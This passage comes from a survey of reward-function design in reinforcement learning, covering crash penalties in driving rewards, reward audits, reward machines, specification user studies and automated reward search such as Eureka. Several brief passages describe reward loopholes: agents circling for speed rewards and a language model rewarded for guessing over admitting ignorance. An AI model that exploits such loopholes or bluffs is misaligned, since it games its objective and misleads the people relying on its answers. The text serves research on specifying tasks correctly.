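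[p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of the route

The 0.5 is the half of the route driven before the crash. In the example, five completed trips plus that half make 5.5 routes per crash, or 55 kilometers for a 10-kilometer route.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest subtracts at least 500 for a collision and only 0.1 for each tenth of a second on the road. Under that reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still score higher by driving than by parking.

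The human figures are rough. Knox and colleagues started from police-reported collisions for sober teenagers and multiplied the rate by 37 to allow for alcohol. Police reports leave out many small scrapes that a simulator might count. The measure also depends on the length of the route, so the same rewards for success and failure look ten times stricter on a route ten times as long. But neither problem is likely to explain a factor of 2,000, and the result is poor even when measured per trip. A reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections gives 1 for arriving and −10 for a collision. Without its small time penalty, crossing would earn more on average than not crossing as long as fewer than one attempt in eleven ended in a collision.

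A designer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk to a penalty. If a completed trip returns 10 and people accept one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty for a crash has to be 99,990. Few designers would choose that number by intuition. Even then, the algorithm may undo the penalty, because some algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range. In Knox's example, a collision gives a reward of −1,000,000 and arriving gives 1. Clipping them to between −1 and 1 makes them equal in size, so driving has a higher expected return than parking as long as fewer than half of all trips end in a crash.

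The same arithmetic applies to a language model that can answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and an admission earn 0, guessing never earns less than admitting ignorance. A designer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 90 percent likely to be right has to set the reward for a wrong answer to −9.

### Whether a car can learn under a heavy penalty

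Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained car crashes constantly, so under a heavy penalty the algorithm may correctly learn that driving is not worth the risk and settle on never moving. GT Sophy's team saw a milder form of this when a higher collision penalty made the agent timid.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a smaller crash penalty in the true reward. The largest penalty a car can tolerate in training depends on how well it already drives, so a penalty that suits early training will be too small later, but the true reward should not change with the car's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or adding a temporary shaping term that the designer states separately. The term first offsets most of the crash penalty, then shrinks until the penalty reaches its true size.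 Once the term is gone, the best policy is the same as it would have been without it.

Suppose the true penalty is 99,990 and the car still crashes once in 1,000 trips when the shaping ends. Its expected return is about −90 per trip, so further training may teach it to stay parked. Staying parked is the right result, though inconvenient for the designer, because the car crashes ten times as often as people accept.

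The paper does not test this scheme. It leaves for future work a demonstration that agents can learn from rewards that pass the first three checks, so in 2023 the answer to the practical objection was plausible but had no experimental support.

Others reject the premise that a reward should rank outcomes. The Alignment Forum post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained agents do not generally pursue reward. It describes reward as a signal that shapes the agent during training, and criticizes the common habit of reading it as a statement of how good each situation is. If that is right, a lenient crash penalty could be acceptable as long as it produces a careful driver. But someone still has to decide whether the driver is careful enough, which requires a measure that ranks outcomes properly. Knox and colleagues intended their checks for such performance measures as well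 as for rewards, so a designer who accepts the post's argument still has reason to use them, mainly on the performance measure.

### The checks that call for more judgment

The fourth check requires a trained policy. When the policy does something undesirable, the designer changes the recorded trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behavior, then compares the returns of the original and edited trajectories. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that trial and error had already removed them.

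To find missing attributes, they compared the rewards with their own list of what matters in driving, from progress and fuel to the effects on people outside the car. All ten rewards they examined closely lacked something on the list. This is their most subjective finding, since a different list would give a different count. Even with an agreed list, it can be unclear whether a reward term covers an item. For example, a penalty for acceleration partly covers passengers' comfort, but not the fear of a passenger whose car brakes later than a human driver would, even if safely.

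Redundant attributes cause the opposite problem. A reward function that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. Deleting either penalty would leave a gap, because only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. The solution is to split the collision penalty into injuries, damage to other property and damage to the car, and then drop the last part.

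The seventh check is for trial and error, which all eight author teams who described their design process said they had used. Knox and colleagues accept it in the two cases described earlier, for shaping terms and for a changed understanding of the task. Otherwise, they warn that the final reward may suit only the algorithm and the length of training used to tune it. They suspect that designers often train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, which takes the reward outside the conditions in which it was tested. Trial and error also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward was fitted to one of them.

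Only one of the ten papers gave all the details needed to work out what the agent was maximizing, so the eighth check is more than a formality. For example, the effect of a discount factor of 0.99 depends on the length of a time step. With steps of a tenth of a second, a reward falls to 10 percent of its value after 23 seconds. With steps of two seconds, it takes nearly eight minutes. Driving papers in the audit used both step lengths, so a reader couldn't tell from the discount factor alone whether rewards at the next junction counted for much. Knox advises against discounting when defining any task that ends, whatever the algorithm does internally, partly because people don't judge outcomes that way.

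### Evidence since the audit

Later reviews of driving research suggest that the problems persisted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the terms for safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules were often poorly formulated, lacked standardization and ignored the driving context. It calls for a framework for validating rewards. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier work are too simple for real roads. Much like Knox, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends first deciding what counts as completing the task, then adding only the terms needed to judge how well the car behaved, since extra terms are harder to tune and can obscure the main aim.

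These are general criticisms, and there seems to be no later count to compare with the seven rewards out of nine. We therefore don't know whether a driving reward published in 2026 is less likely to rank a crash above staying parked. Checking a reward takes only a few lines of arithmetic once its full definition is available.

Outside driving, the best evidence is about how people design rewards rather than the rewards themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The warning from the seventh check therefore probably applies widely, but the survey doesn't show how many of those rewards would fail the first three checks.

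### Reward Reports

If incomplete descriptions hide mistakes, one remedy is to require better ones. A group of researchers proposed that developers record the design choices behind a reinforcement learning system in documents called Reward Reports and keep them up to date. According to AIhub's *designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022), the aim is to assess and monitor risks before and after deployment. Monitoring continues after deployment because these systems learn from feedback over time, so their harms can differ from those of a model trained once on a fixed set of data. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary by one of the group, presents the project as a contribution to public policy and public understanding of the technology.

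This goes further than the eighth check, which requires only a complete statement of the problem and the reasons for it. A document that developers revise could also record whether a change to the reward altered the task or the shaping, which designers seldom write down. It could not show that the choices were good. CARLA's designers, for example, published their full reward formula, but its crash penalty was still negligible.

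### From finding faults to choosing a reward

Unlike watching trained agents, the second and third checks can expose a dangerous reward before anybody spends money on training. The results of the checks also do not depend on the algorithm. But a pass or fail result shows little about how good a reward is, so Muslimani and colleagues propose a score for how closely a reward agrees with a person's rankings.

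A larger limit is that the checks can find faults in a reward function, but they don't produce one. If a completed trip earns 10, a crash penalty of either 100,000 or 1,000,000 would make crashing worse than staying parked. Choosing between those penalties requires a stated risk tolerance. Knox and colleagues offer only wide bounds for it, based on American law, which forbids drunk driving but lets sober 16-year-olds drive.

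They also tried to write three terms of a driving reward and had difficulty with each. For progress, they considered the fraction of the route that the car covers. But a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, and they would much prefer the second for their own commutes. A term for obeying the law would have to add up fines, hours in court and perhaps time in prison, which have no common unit. A term for passengers' experience could use surveys, but these are disruptive and people report their experience unreliably.

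Their most promising idea is to express every outcome in money, so that the terms need no weights. Governments already do this for some outcomes. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. If a completed trip is worth $10, one death cancels the benefit of 1.16 million trips. The penalty for a death then has a basis outside the designer's intuition, though people will disagree about the prices, and many outcomes have no price.

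In a 2024 lecture, Knox still told designers that "There are no best practices!", adding "Well, not yet," and sketched some possible steps. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, have since proposed a full procedure meant to produce a reward, not only test one.

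## Step-by-step procedures for building a reward from a task description

Shi and Knox intend their procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. It turns a task described in ordinary language into a reward function that is a weighted sum. The designer works out what the task is for, chooses which quantities to reward, and answers questions that determine the weights.

### From objectives to measurable outcomes

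The designer lists every objective that comes to mind and asks why each one matters. If the answer is another objective, the designer asks why that one matters too. In the driving example, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time, while avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes matters because it saves money. Driving safely and smoothly matters because it reduces collisions and discomfort. The idea comes from Ralph Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, which advises people to decide what they value before they look at their options.

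The designer stops when the remaining objectives cover the task "satisfactorily", and people can disagree about when that is. Someone could go on to ask why saving time matters and end up with happiness, which is hard to measure.

Each remaining objective then needs at least one measurable variable. Trip duration and cost are easy to measure, and passengers can rate their satisfaction. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). These are weaker measures, because braking hard to avoid a pedestrian also produces a high peak. Shi and Knox recommend using several measures when an agent could exploit one, but offer no test of whether the set is good enough.

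### Choosing terms on a causal graph

This usually produces more variables than the designer wants, and many of them overlap. The designer therefore draws an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and gives each variable a score that is higher if, for example, it is harder to measure. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The aim is to cover everything the designer cares about by selecting variables with the lowest total score.

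Suppose the designer cares about trip time and fuel use, and speed is the only cause of both in the graph. Selecting speed has a cost of 1, selecting trip time a cost of 2, and selecting fuel use a cost of 3. Selecting time and fuel use directly has a total cost of 5. Speed covers both at a cost of 1, so the lowest-cost cover is speed alone.

If congestion, with a cost of 4, is added as another cause of trip time, speed no longer covers trip time by itself. The lowest-cost selection becomes speed plus trip time, with a total cost of 3. Because speed affects trip time, a reward that includes both may count some things twice unless the weights correct for it.

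Checking every combination would take too long on a large graph, but Shi and Knox prove that the problem is equivalent to a standard one. A selection works exactly when it blocks every path from a variable without causes to a variable the designer cares about. The selection that does this at the lowest total cost is called a minimum cut. If each variable is a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, the cost of the minimum cut equals the largest flow the pipes can carry. Fast algorithms for computing that flow have existed for decades. In the first example, all the flow passes through speed, which has a capacity of 1, so the minimum cut also has a cost of 1.

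### Whether rewards for means come back

The minimum cut is optimal for the graph, but speed alone is a bad reward for driving. A car could earn it by circling the block at full speed and never arriving, like the bicycle that rode around its starting point. This problem arises because the graph omits route length, which also affects trip time. If the graph included route length, speed alone would no longer account for trip time, but the designer has to think of including it and any other cause the agent might exploit.

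Even a complete graph would not be enough, because its arrows don't show whether one variable raises or lowers another. Suppose people value an hour at $20 and have to travel 100 kilometers. Fuel costs $10 at 50 kilometers an hour, $16 at 100 and $26 at 150. With the value of their time included, the trip costs $50, $36 and about $39, so they would choose 100. Going faster saves time but uses more fuel, so the best speed is in between. But a positive weight on speed favors 150 and a negative weight favors 50, so no weight favors 100.

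The designer could replace speed with the difference from the best speed, since the variables need not be linear. But they would have to know the best speed in advance, and the reward would become wrong when fuel prices changed. Knox made the same objection to rewarding steps toward a goal that somebody might move.

Shi and Knox criticize shaping for building in people's beliefs about how to do a task, but their own procedure also allows rewards for means. The designer can replace an outcome that is unobservable in training with one of its causes, and can add shaping terms from higher up the graph if the agent learns too little from the other terms. The costs give some protection, since they can reflect a variable's quality as well as how hard it is to measure. If the designer considers speed a poor substitute and raises its cost to 6, the lowest-cost cover becomes trip time and fuel use.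 In that case, though, the designer's opinion of speed determines the result.

### Fitting the weights with questions

A person sets the weights by comparing hypothetical trips. Suppose only time and money matter, and the options are a 30-minute trip for $10 and a 40-minute trip for $6. Someone who prefers the faster trip values ten minutes at more than $4, or more than 40 cents a minute. If the same person would rather take 40 minutes for $2 than 30 minutes for $10, they value a minute at less than 80 cents. The next comparison can test 60 cents a minute.

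With more terms, the possible weights fill a region with one dimension for each term, and each answer rules out the part on one side of a flat boundary. The algorithm chooses a question whose boundary passes through the center of the remaining region, so that either answer removes a large share of it. It can always construct such a question because the trips are invented. A fixed collection of recorded trips might not contain a suitable pair.

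The number of questions grows in proportion to

n log(nR/ε)

where n is the number of terms, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the tolerance. For five terms, R = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, this gives 5 × log₂(500), or about 45. The formula omits a constant factor, so the real number could be several times higher. Even so, a person could answer 45 questions in an afternoon, whereas a single GT Sophy experiment took at least a week. Ten times the precision adds only about 17 questions. The number of terms matters more: a reward with 34 terms, like that of Rangapur and colleagues, would need about 400.

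A tolerance of 0.01 can be too loose when the weights differ greatly in size. In the earlier driving example, accepting one crash in 10,000 trips required a penalty of 99,990 against a reward of 10 for a completed trip. If the weight on crashes is 1, the weight on completed trips should be about 0.0001. But a weight of 0.01 would also fall within the tolerance, and it would make about one crash in 100 trips acceptable. The designer can avoid this by measuring crashes in smaller units or by tightening the tolerance to 0.00001, which brings the count to about 95.

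### Consistent answers and the lack of tests

The procedure assumes that the designer can determine what causes what, that the reward is a linear sum, and that the answers never conflict. The speed example shows how the first two assumptions can fail. A linear sum also handles deadlines poorly. For someone with a flight to catch, the tenth minute of delay may matter more than the first nine together, so the designer would need a separate variable for missing the flight.

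The assumption about answers is the hardest to check, because the algorithm never asks a question that earlier answers have already settled. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage because it guarantees that no answers conflict, but it also hides mistakes. Suppose a minute is worth 60 cents to someone who mistakenly picks the cheaper trip on the first question. That answer rules out every value above 40 cents. All the later answers will push the estimate up toward 40 cents, and it will settle there with no sign of an error.

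Someone who answers correctly 98 percent of the time has only about a 40 percent chance of getting 45 answers right in a row. Late mistakes do little harm because the remaining options are close together, but an early one can be serious. Repeating a few questions would catch some of these errors.

Shi and Knox report no experiments on people or trained agents. The closest evidence comes from a related method, EARS. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests it in simulators for pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway traffic. One language model plays the person with the task, another plays a facilitator, and they agree on the reward terms. Preferences between imagined trajectories then set their weights.

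The researchers used two target rewards for each simulator. They scored each new reward from −1 to 1 by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matched the target's. On one of the insulin targets, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description scored 0.27, while EARS scored 0.85 when a model used the same description to answer the preference questions. Direct writing did no better with a far more detailed description, scoring 0.21. On one of the highway targets, however, EARS did worse than direct writing.

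These results give some support for setting weights by comparisons instead of descriptions. But EARS used 1,000 preferences even when simulated judges made no mistakes, far more than 45, though it may have needed fewer. No people answered the questions, and nobody trained a policy on the resulting rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible.

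### Writing a task as a reward machine

A weighted sum of totals cannot express the order in which things must happen. Suppose an office robot must collect coffee and mail, then bring both to an office. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so unless the state includes what the robot is carrying, the robot gets the same reward for arriving with both items as for arriving with neither.

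A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is an automaton, meaning a set of phases with rules for moving between them, and each move gives a reward. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, use this task as an example, with the further condition that the robot must not step on fragile decorations. Their machine works roughly as follows:

| Phase | Event | Next phase | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
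| Has nothing | Gets coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has nothing | Gets mail | Has mail | 0 |
| Has coffee | Gets mail | Has both | 0 |
| Has mail | Gets coffee | Has both | 0 |
| Has both | Reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Any unfinished phase | Steps on a decoration | Failed | −∞ |

The agent observes the current phase along with the state of the environment, so standard algorithms can train it. The designer can also use the phases to give the agent safe hints, by computing a potential for each phase from the rewards still ahead and then using the formula from Ng and colleagues.

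The reward machine specifies the order of events but not how much risk is acceptable. If touching a decoration has a reward of −∞, even a tiny chance of touching one can make standing still the best policy. If the penalty is finite, its size has to be chosen in the same way as the penalty for a car crash.

Instead of drawing the machine, a designer can write a formula and have a program translate it. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". If d means stepping on a decoration, c getting coffee, m getting mail and o reaching the office, the task is

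G¬d ∧ (F(c ∧ F(m ∧ F o)) ∨ F(m ∧ F(c ∧ F o)))

In words, the robot must never step on a decoration, and must eventually get the coffee and the mail, in either order, and then reach the office. The lecture's version also requires the robot to stop there. The machine for this task needs only six phases, but in the worst case the size of the machine is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A formula of length 5 could need 2 to the power of 32, or about four billion, phases.

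Language models can now do much of this translation. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) had a model write a reward machine ten times for each of 12 tasks. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, so a program could reject them. But the task descriptions were already precise, such as "pick up a red box, then a green one, then a blue one", so the test gives little evidence about vaguer requests.

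Determining when an event had happened was harder. According to Parac and Ardon, *ARM-FM* (2025), an earlier system for writing reward machines, relies on the environment's source code for this. They instead used a vision model that examines images, and trained the policies with expert-written machines. A simulated robot succeeded 73 percent of the time at putting a cube in a drawer and opening a window, compared with 2 percent or less when a vision model judged the whole task at once. On a task that involved closing and locking a drawer and a window, it succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent with perfect event labels. The vision model was least reliable at recognizing that the drawer and window were closed.

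### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

In the two-state task described earlier, an ordinary reward could still rule out the forbidden policy if the acceptable ones differed in value, but in some tasks even that is impossible. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. A smaller version with two rooms shows why no ordinary reward works. The agent turns left or right in each room, earning L₁ or R₁ in the first and L₂ or R₂ in the second. The acceptable policies, which turn the same way twice, earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. A reward machine can solve this by recording the first turn and rewarding a second turn that matches it.

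Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable ordinary reward or shows that none exists. It first computes how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting less, under each acceptable policy and each policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. A policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the state's unknown reward. The algorithm then searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and the unacceptable policies in this group a lower one, with the largest possible gap. This search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If no gap above zero is possible, no suitable reward exists.

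On a small grid with a goal and a fire, an agent learned acceptable behavior faster from such a reward than from the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. This is expected, because the designer had already specified the acceptable policies. The algorithm also needs the exact probabilities of everything that can happen in the environment. Uncertainty about the environment can make the problem unsolvable. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

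### Goals without a deadline

Temporal logic can express goals that no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must eventually reach a goal and has two actions. On each try, one action has a small probability of leading to the goal, the other has the same probability of leading to a permanent trap, and otherwise nothing happens. Training can restart after a trap, but until the agent has reached either the goal or the trap, it can only guess which action is right.

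To have a 90 percent chance of learning the right action, the agent needs at least log(0.2)/log(1 − p) tries. That is about 1,600 if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of tries fixed in advance is sure to be enough. The three researchers prove that the same problem affects every temporal-logic goal except those that a fixed number of steps can settle, such as reaching the goal within 100 steps. Discounted rewards avoid the problem because, when p is tiny, the goal takes so long to reach that it adds almost nothing to the return.

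This is a serious obstacle for anyone who needs a guarantee, but learning may still succeed in a particular environment. Setting a deadline restores the guarantee, as does knowing a minimum value for p. A deadline is often reasonable, but the designer has to choose its length, and a robot with 100 steps left may take risks that one with 1,000 left would avoid.

### A guide for software tasks

Success is often easier to recognize in software, because a program can compile the code and run tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and derives a four-step guide from them.

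The designer begins with the strongest check available. Tests are the main reward if they take few resources to run. If they take many, the designer runs them selectively. If there are no tests, the designer uses the closest substitute, such as similarity to a reference answer or a model of people's preferences.

The next step is to add other terms without letting them outweigh correctness. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, while readability and similarity to a reference solution earn up to 0.6 each. A program that fails the tests could then earn 1.2, more than a working program that scores zero on both extras. The guide therefore recommends rewarding the extras only when the program is correct. Posterior-GRPO, one of the systems reviewed, rewards good reasoning only when the code works.

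The designer then decides how often to give a reward. If a program can reliably check intermediate steps, each step can earn a reward. Otherwise, only the finished program should earn one. The final step is to choose benchmarks and measures that suit the type of reward. For ranking tasks, such as finding the file that contains a bug, the guide lists the same metrics for the reward and the evaluation, so the evaluation could not expose a badly chosen metric. Masud and colleagues also propose a reporting standard that would help with this, in which researchers report how closely a substitute tracks the real check and how each term affects the final result.

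The review includes no new experiments, so the rules rest mainly on what published systems do and why. This evidence supports relying on tests fairly well, since many of the systems do so, but it supports some other rules less well. For example, the guide recommends putting all terms on a common scale before adding them for code completion, although the review found that papers rarely report doing this. The review also excluded papers that used plain task success without analyzing the reward, so it cannot show whether an elaborate reward works better than a simple one.

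### Whether people can write and check specifications

These procedures depend on somebody stating the task correctly. Researchers often present formal logic as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made such claims, none of which had tested them on people other than the authors. They then asked 62 people whether specifications in a related logic would guarantee a win in a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants chose the right answer from three options 45 percent of the time. They tended to approve specifications and usually failed to notice when one allowed a loss. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were overconfident.

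Writing specifications is also difficult. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers made many mistakes when translating English into LTL but did well when translating LTL into English. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants tended to disagree that the specification they had written captured what they meant, and specifications inferred from their demonstrations were more reliable. By contrast, participants in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) had no training in logic but could write and understand formal queries about an agent's behavior using a purpose-built interface. A good interface may therefore matter more than training, although asking about behavior is probably easier than checking that a specification rules out every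 failure.

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise find rewards harder to use than goals. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, blocks being stacked and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal, which was a list of facts that must be true at the end, and filled in a reward, which was a table of points for taking certain actions when certain facts were true. Another 15 people saw a goal or a reward and predicted the resulting behavior. Two smaller follow-ups changed the writing task.

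| Task | Answers of each type | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, original videos | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, videos that highlight facts becoming false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, points for facts without actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behavior | 45 | 93% | 91% |

Goals did poorly in the first row because participants often listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. A reward can include points for such facts and still produce the right behavior. The gap disappeared when new videos showed which facts became false.

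The scoring also favored rewards, because a reward that could produce the behavior in the video counted as correct even if it allowed other behavior, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Excluding rewards that allowed other behavior lowers the 47 percent to 38 percent. Participants still preferred goals, which 87 percent found easier to write. Rewards took about 80 percent longer to write.

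Rani and colleagues conclude that people without AI expertise specify rewards about as well as goals, but that isn't well enough. The original test used simple settings with six or seven facts and no chance, and more than half of the rewards still failed to produce a behavior that the participants had just watched. Designers usually face a harder task because they have no video of the right behavior to copy. These failures are a reason to let people choose between outcomes instead of writing the numbers themselves, as Shi and Knox propose, but the study did not include that option.

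## Searching for rewards automatically

People can often measure how good a result is even when they cannot write a good reward. For example, counting how often a robot opens a cabinet takes much less skill than finding the right mix of rewards for reaching, gripping and pulling. Given such a measure, a computer can generate many rewards, train a policy on each and keep the reward whose policy scores best. This approach treats reward design as an optimization problem that experiments can solve without a designer's intuition.

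### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the problem a general form. The designer supplies a learning agent, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a task metric F, which they call fitness. The best reward is

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r in one of the environments, E[F(h)] is the average task metric over many such histories, and arg max picks the candidate with the highest average. Later work usually scores only the finished policy. If one reward produces a policy that opens the cabinet 80 percent of the time and another produces one that manages 60 percent, the first reward is better, whatever terms the two contain.

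Other rewards often work better than the obvious candidate, the task metric itself. Singh and colleagues placed agents on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The task metric was fitness, and an agent gained a point of it for each step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

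The best reward function gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, so it penalized thirst by 0.04 although the task metric ignored thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on eating also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because agents rewarded too much for avoiding thirst kept drinking and ate too little.

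With unlimited time, the agent would not need this penalty, because its algorithm eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, and the best policy for eating includes drinking. But the agent lives for only 75,000 steps, which is little time to discover that drinking makes a later meal possible. The penalty builds that knowledge in, though the agent still has to learn where the water is.

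In a second experiment, food appeared inside boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents therefore practiced opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, and already knew how to open them when the food arrived. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding a goal and rewarding curiosity differ only in degree, according to how directly each is connected to fitness.

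In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute such results to the learner's limits. They simulated a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, a reward for eating can't guide the bird's planning, so it wanders at random. They added a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. This encourages the bird to take actions it hasn't taken there recently.

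The extra reward made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, and it did not help one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm. It helped birds between these extremes a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have.

The effect was larger when the bird could see a worm only when on the same square. Rewarded only for eating, it ate about once every 116,000 steps, far less often than a bird that moved at random, which ate once every 167 steps. With the best reward, which gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, the bird ate once every 13 steps. A more capable agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate about once every 9 steps.

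Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a separate reward loses its advantage as the agent's limits disappear. If so, the best training reward depends partly on the learner's weaknesses. This is compatible with stating outcomes first, because the task metric still defines the task. It also fits GT Sophy's success with a progress reward. But it would mean that the best reward a search finds for one learner may not be the best for another.

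### From exhaustive search to tuning weights

Trying every candidate works only when there are few of them. A reward with ten weights and ten possible values for each allows ten billion combinations. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) instead uses genetic programming, which keeps the best programs in a population and produces new ones by altering and recombining them.

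Another method from 2010, described in Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, improves the reward while the agent is running. It treats the agent's planning as a procedure that turns a reward into behavior. A small change to a reward weight slightly changes the probability of each action, which changes how well the agent does by the designer's measure. The method combines these two effects to work out which direction to move each weight. It avoids restarting the agent for every candidate reward, but it typically settles on a reward that is better than similar ones and may not be the best overall.

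Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, used large-scale tuning to choose both the reward and the shape of the neural network for robot navigation. Training took a lot of computation, but the policies worked on a physical robot without further adjustment. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, then tested automatic reward tuning on four simulated control tasks with two learning algorithms. It beat both hand-tuned training and automatic tuning of the algorithm's settings. It often found better policies sooner than tuning the settings did, so a team that can do only one kind of tuning may do better to tune the reward.

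AutoRL adjusts the numbers in a template, but a person still chooses its terms. Language models remove that restriction because they can write the whole formula.

### How Eureka works

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator code that defines what the robot can sense and do, but no existing reward. It then independently writes 16 rewards, each a short Python program that also reports the value of every term in the reward. Some of the programs crash, but the first batch always contained at least one that ran. If each program had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance of all 16 crashing would be one in 65,536.

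The system trains a policy on each working reward, scores the policies with the task metric and keeps the best reward. It then gives the model that reward and numbers showing how each term and the task metric changed during training. The model uses these to write 16 new versions, which may change a weight, replace a formula or add a term. In one example, where a robot hand turns an object, an early version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the reward increased as the fingertips moved away. The revision replaced this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows.

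The list of numbers matters because the task metric measures how well a policy did but not which term was responsible. When the researchers gave the model only the metric, the average score on one of the two groups of tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Revision also helped beyond giving the model more chances to find a good reward, since two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than one round of 32.

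### Eureka against expert-written rewards

The researchers compared Eureka's rewards with reference rewards written by the people who designed the tasks. The 29 tasks involved ten kinds of robot. Nine came from the simulator Isaac Gym and 20 from a benchmark in which two robot hands handle objects. For each task, Eureka ran five separate searches of five rounds, producing 400 rewards in total. The researchers then trained five new policies on each final reward, scored each policy at ten points during training, and averaged the five policies' best scores. They evaluated the reference rewards the same way.

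For the Isaac Gym tasks, they put the scores on a common scale:

(Eureka − sparse) / |reference − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the score after training directly on the task metric. If that score is 2, the reference reward scores 6 and Eureka scores 8, then Eureka's normalized score is (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5. For the two-handed tasks, the researchers compared success rates directly.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat the reference rewards on 83 percent of the 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent. The 83 percent figure appears to include ties, because in their breakdown Eureka matched or exceeded the reference on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the other 20, or 24 of 29 in total.

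The comparison favored the reference rewards in that the algorithm's settings had been tuned to work well with them. But Eureka could try 400 rewards against the same metric that decided the result, and nobody recorded how many versions the human designers tried. The result therefore shows that a search with a good simulator can beat the rewards that come with benchmarks, though it is weaker evidence of how well the same experts could have done with 400 attempts.

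Eureka's rewards often differed greatly from the human ones, particularly on hard tasks. A few were negatively correlated with the human rewards and still worked much better. When the search started from a reference reward instead of from scratch, it beat both the reference and ordinary Eureka on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying which quantities matter and worse at turning them into a reward. This fits the experience of the designers described earlier, who could explain every term in their rewards but not the weights they had chosen.

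The system also helped to train a simulated hand to spin a pen, which the researchers say nobody had achieved before. The reward alone was not enough, because policies that started directly on spinning could not complete a single cycle. The hand first had to learn to turn the pen to random positions.

### Replacing the metric with a judge that watches

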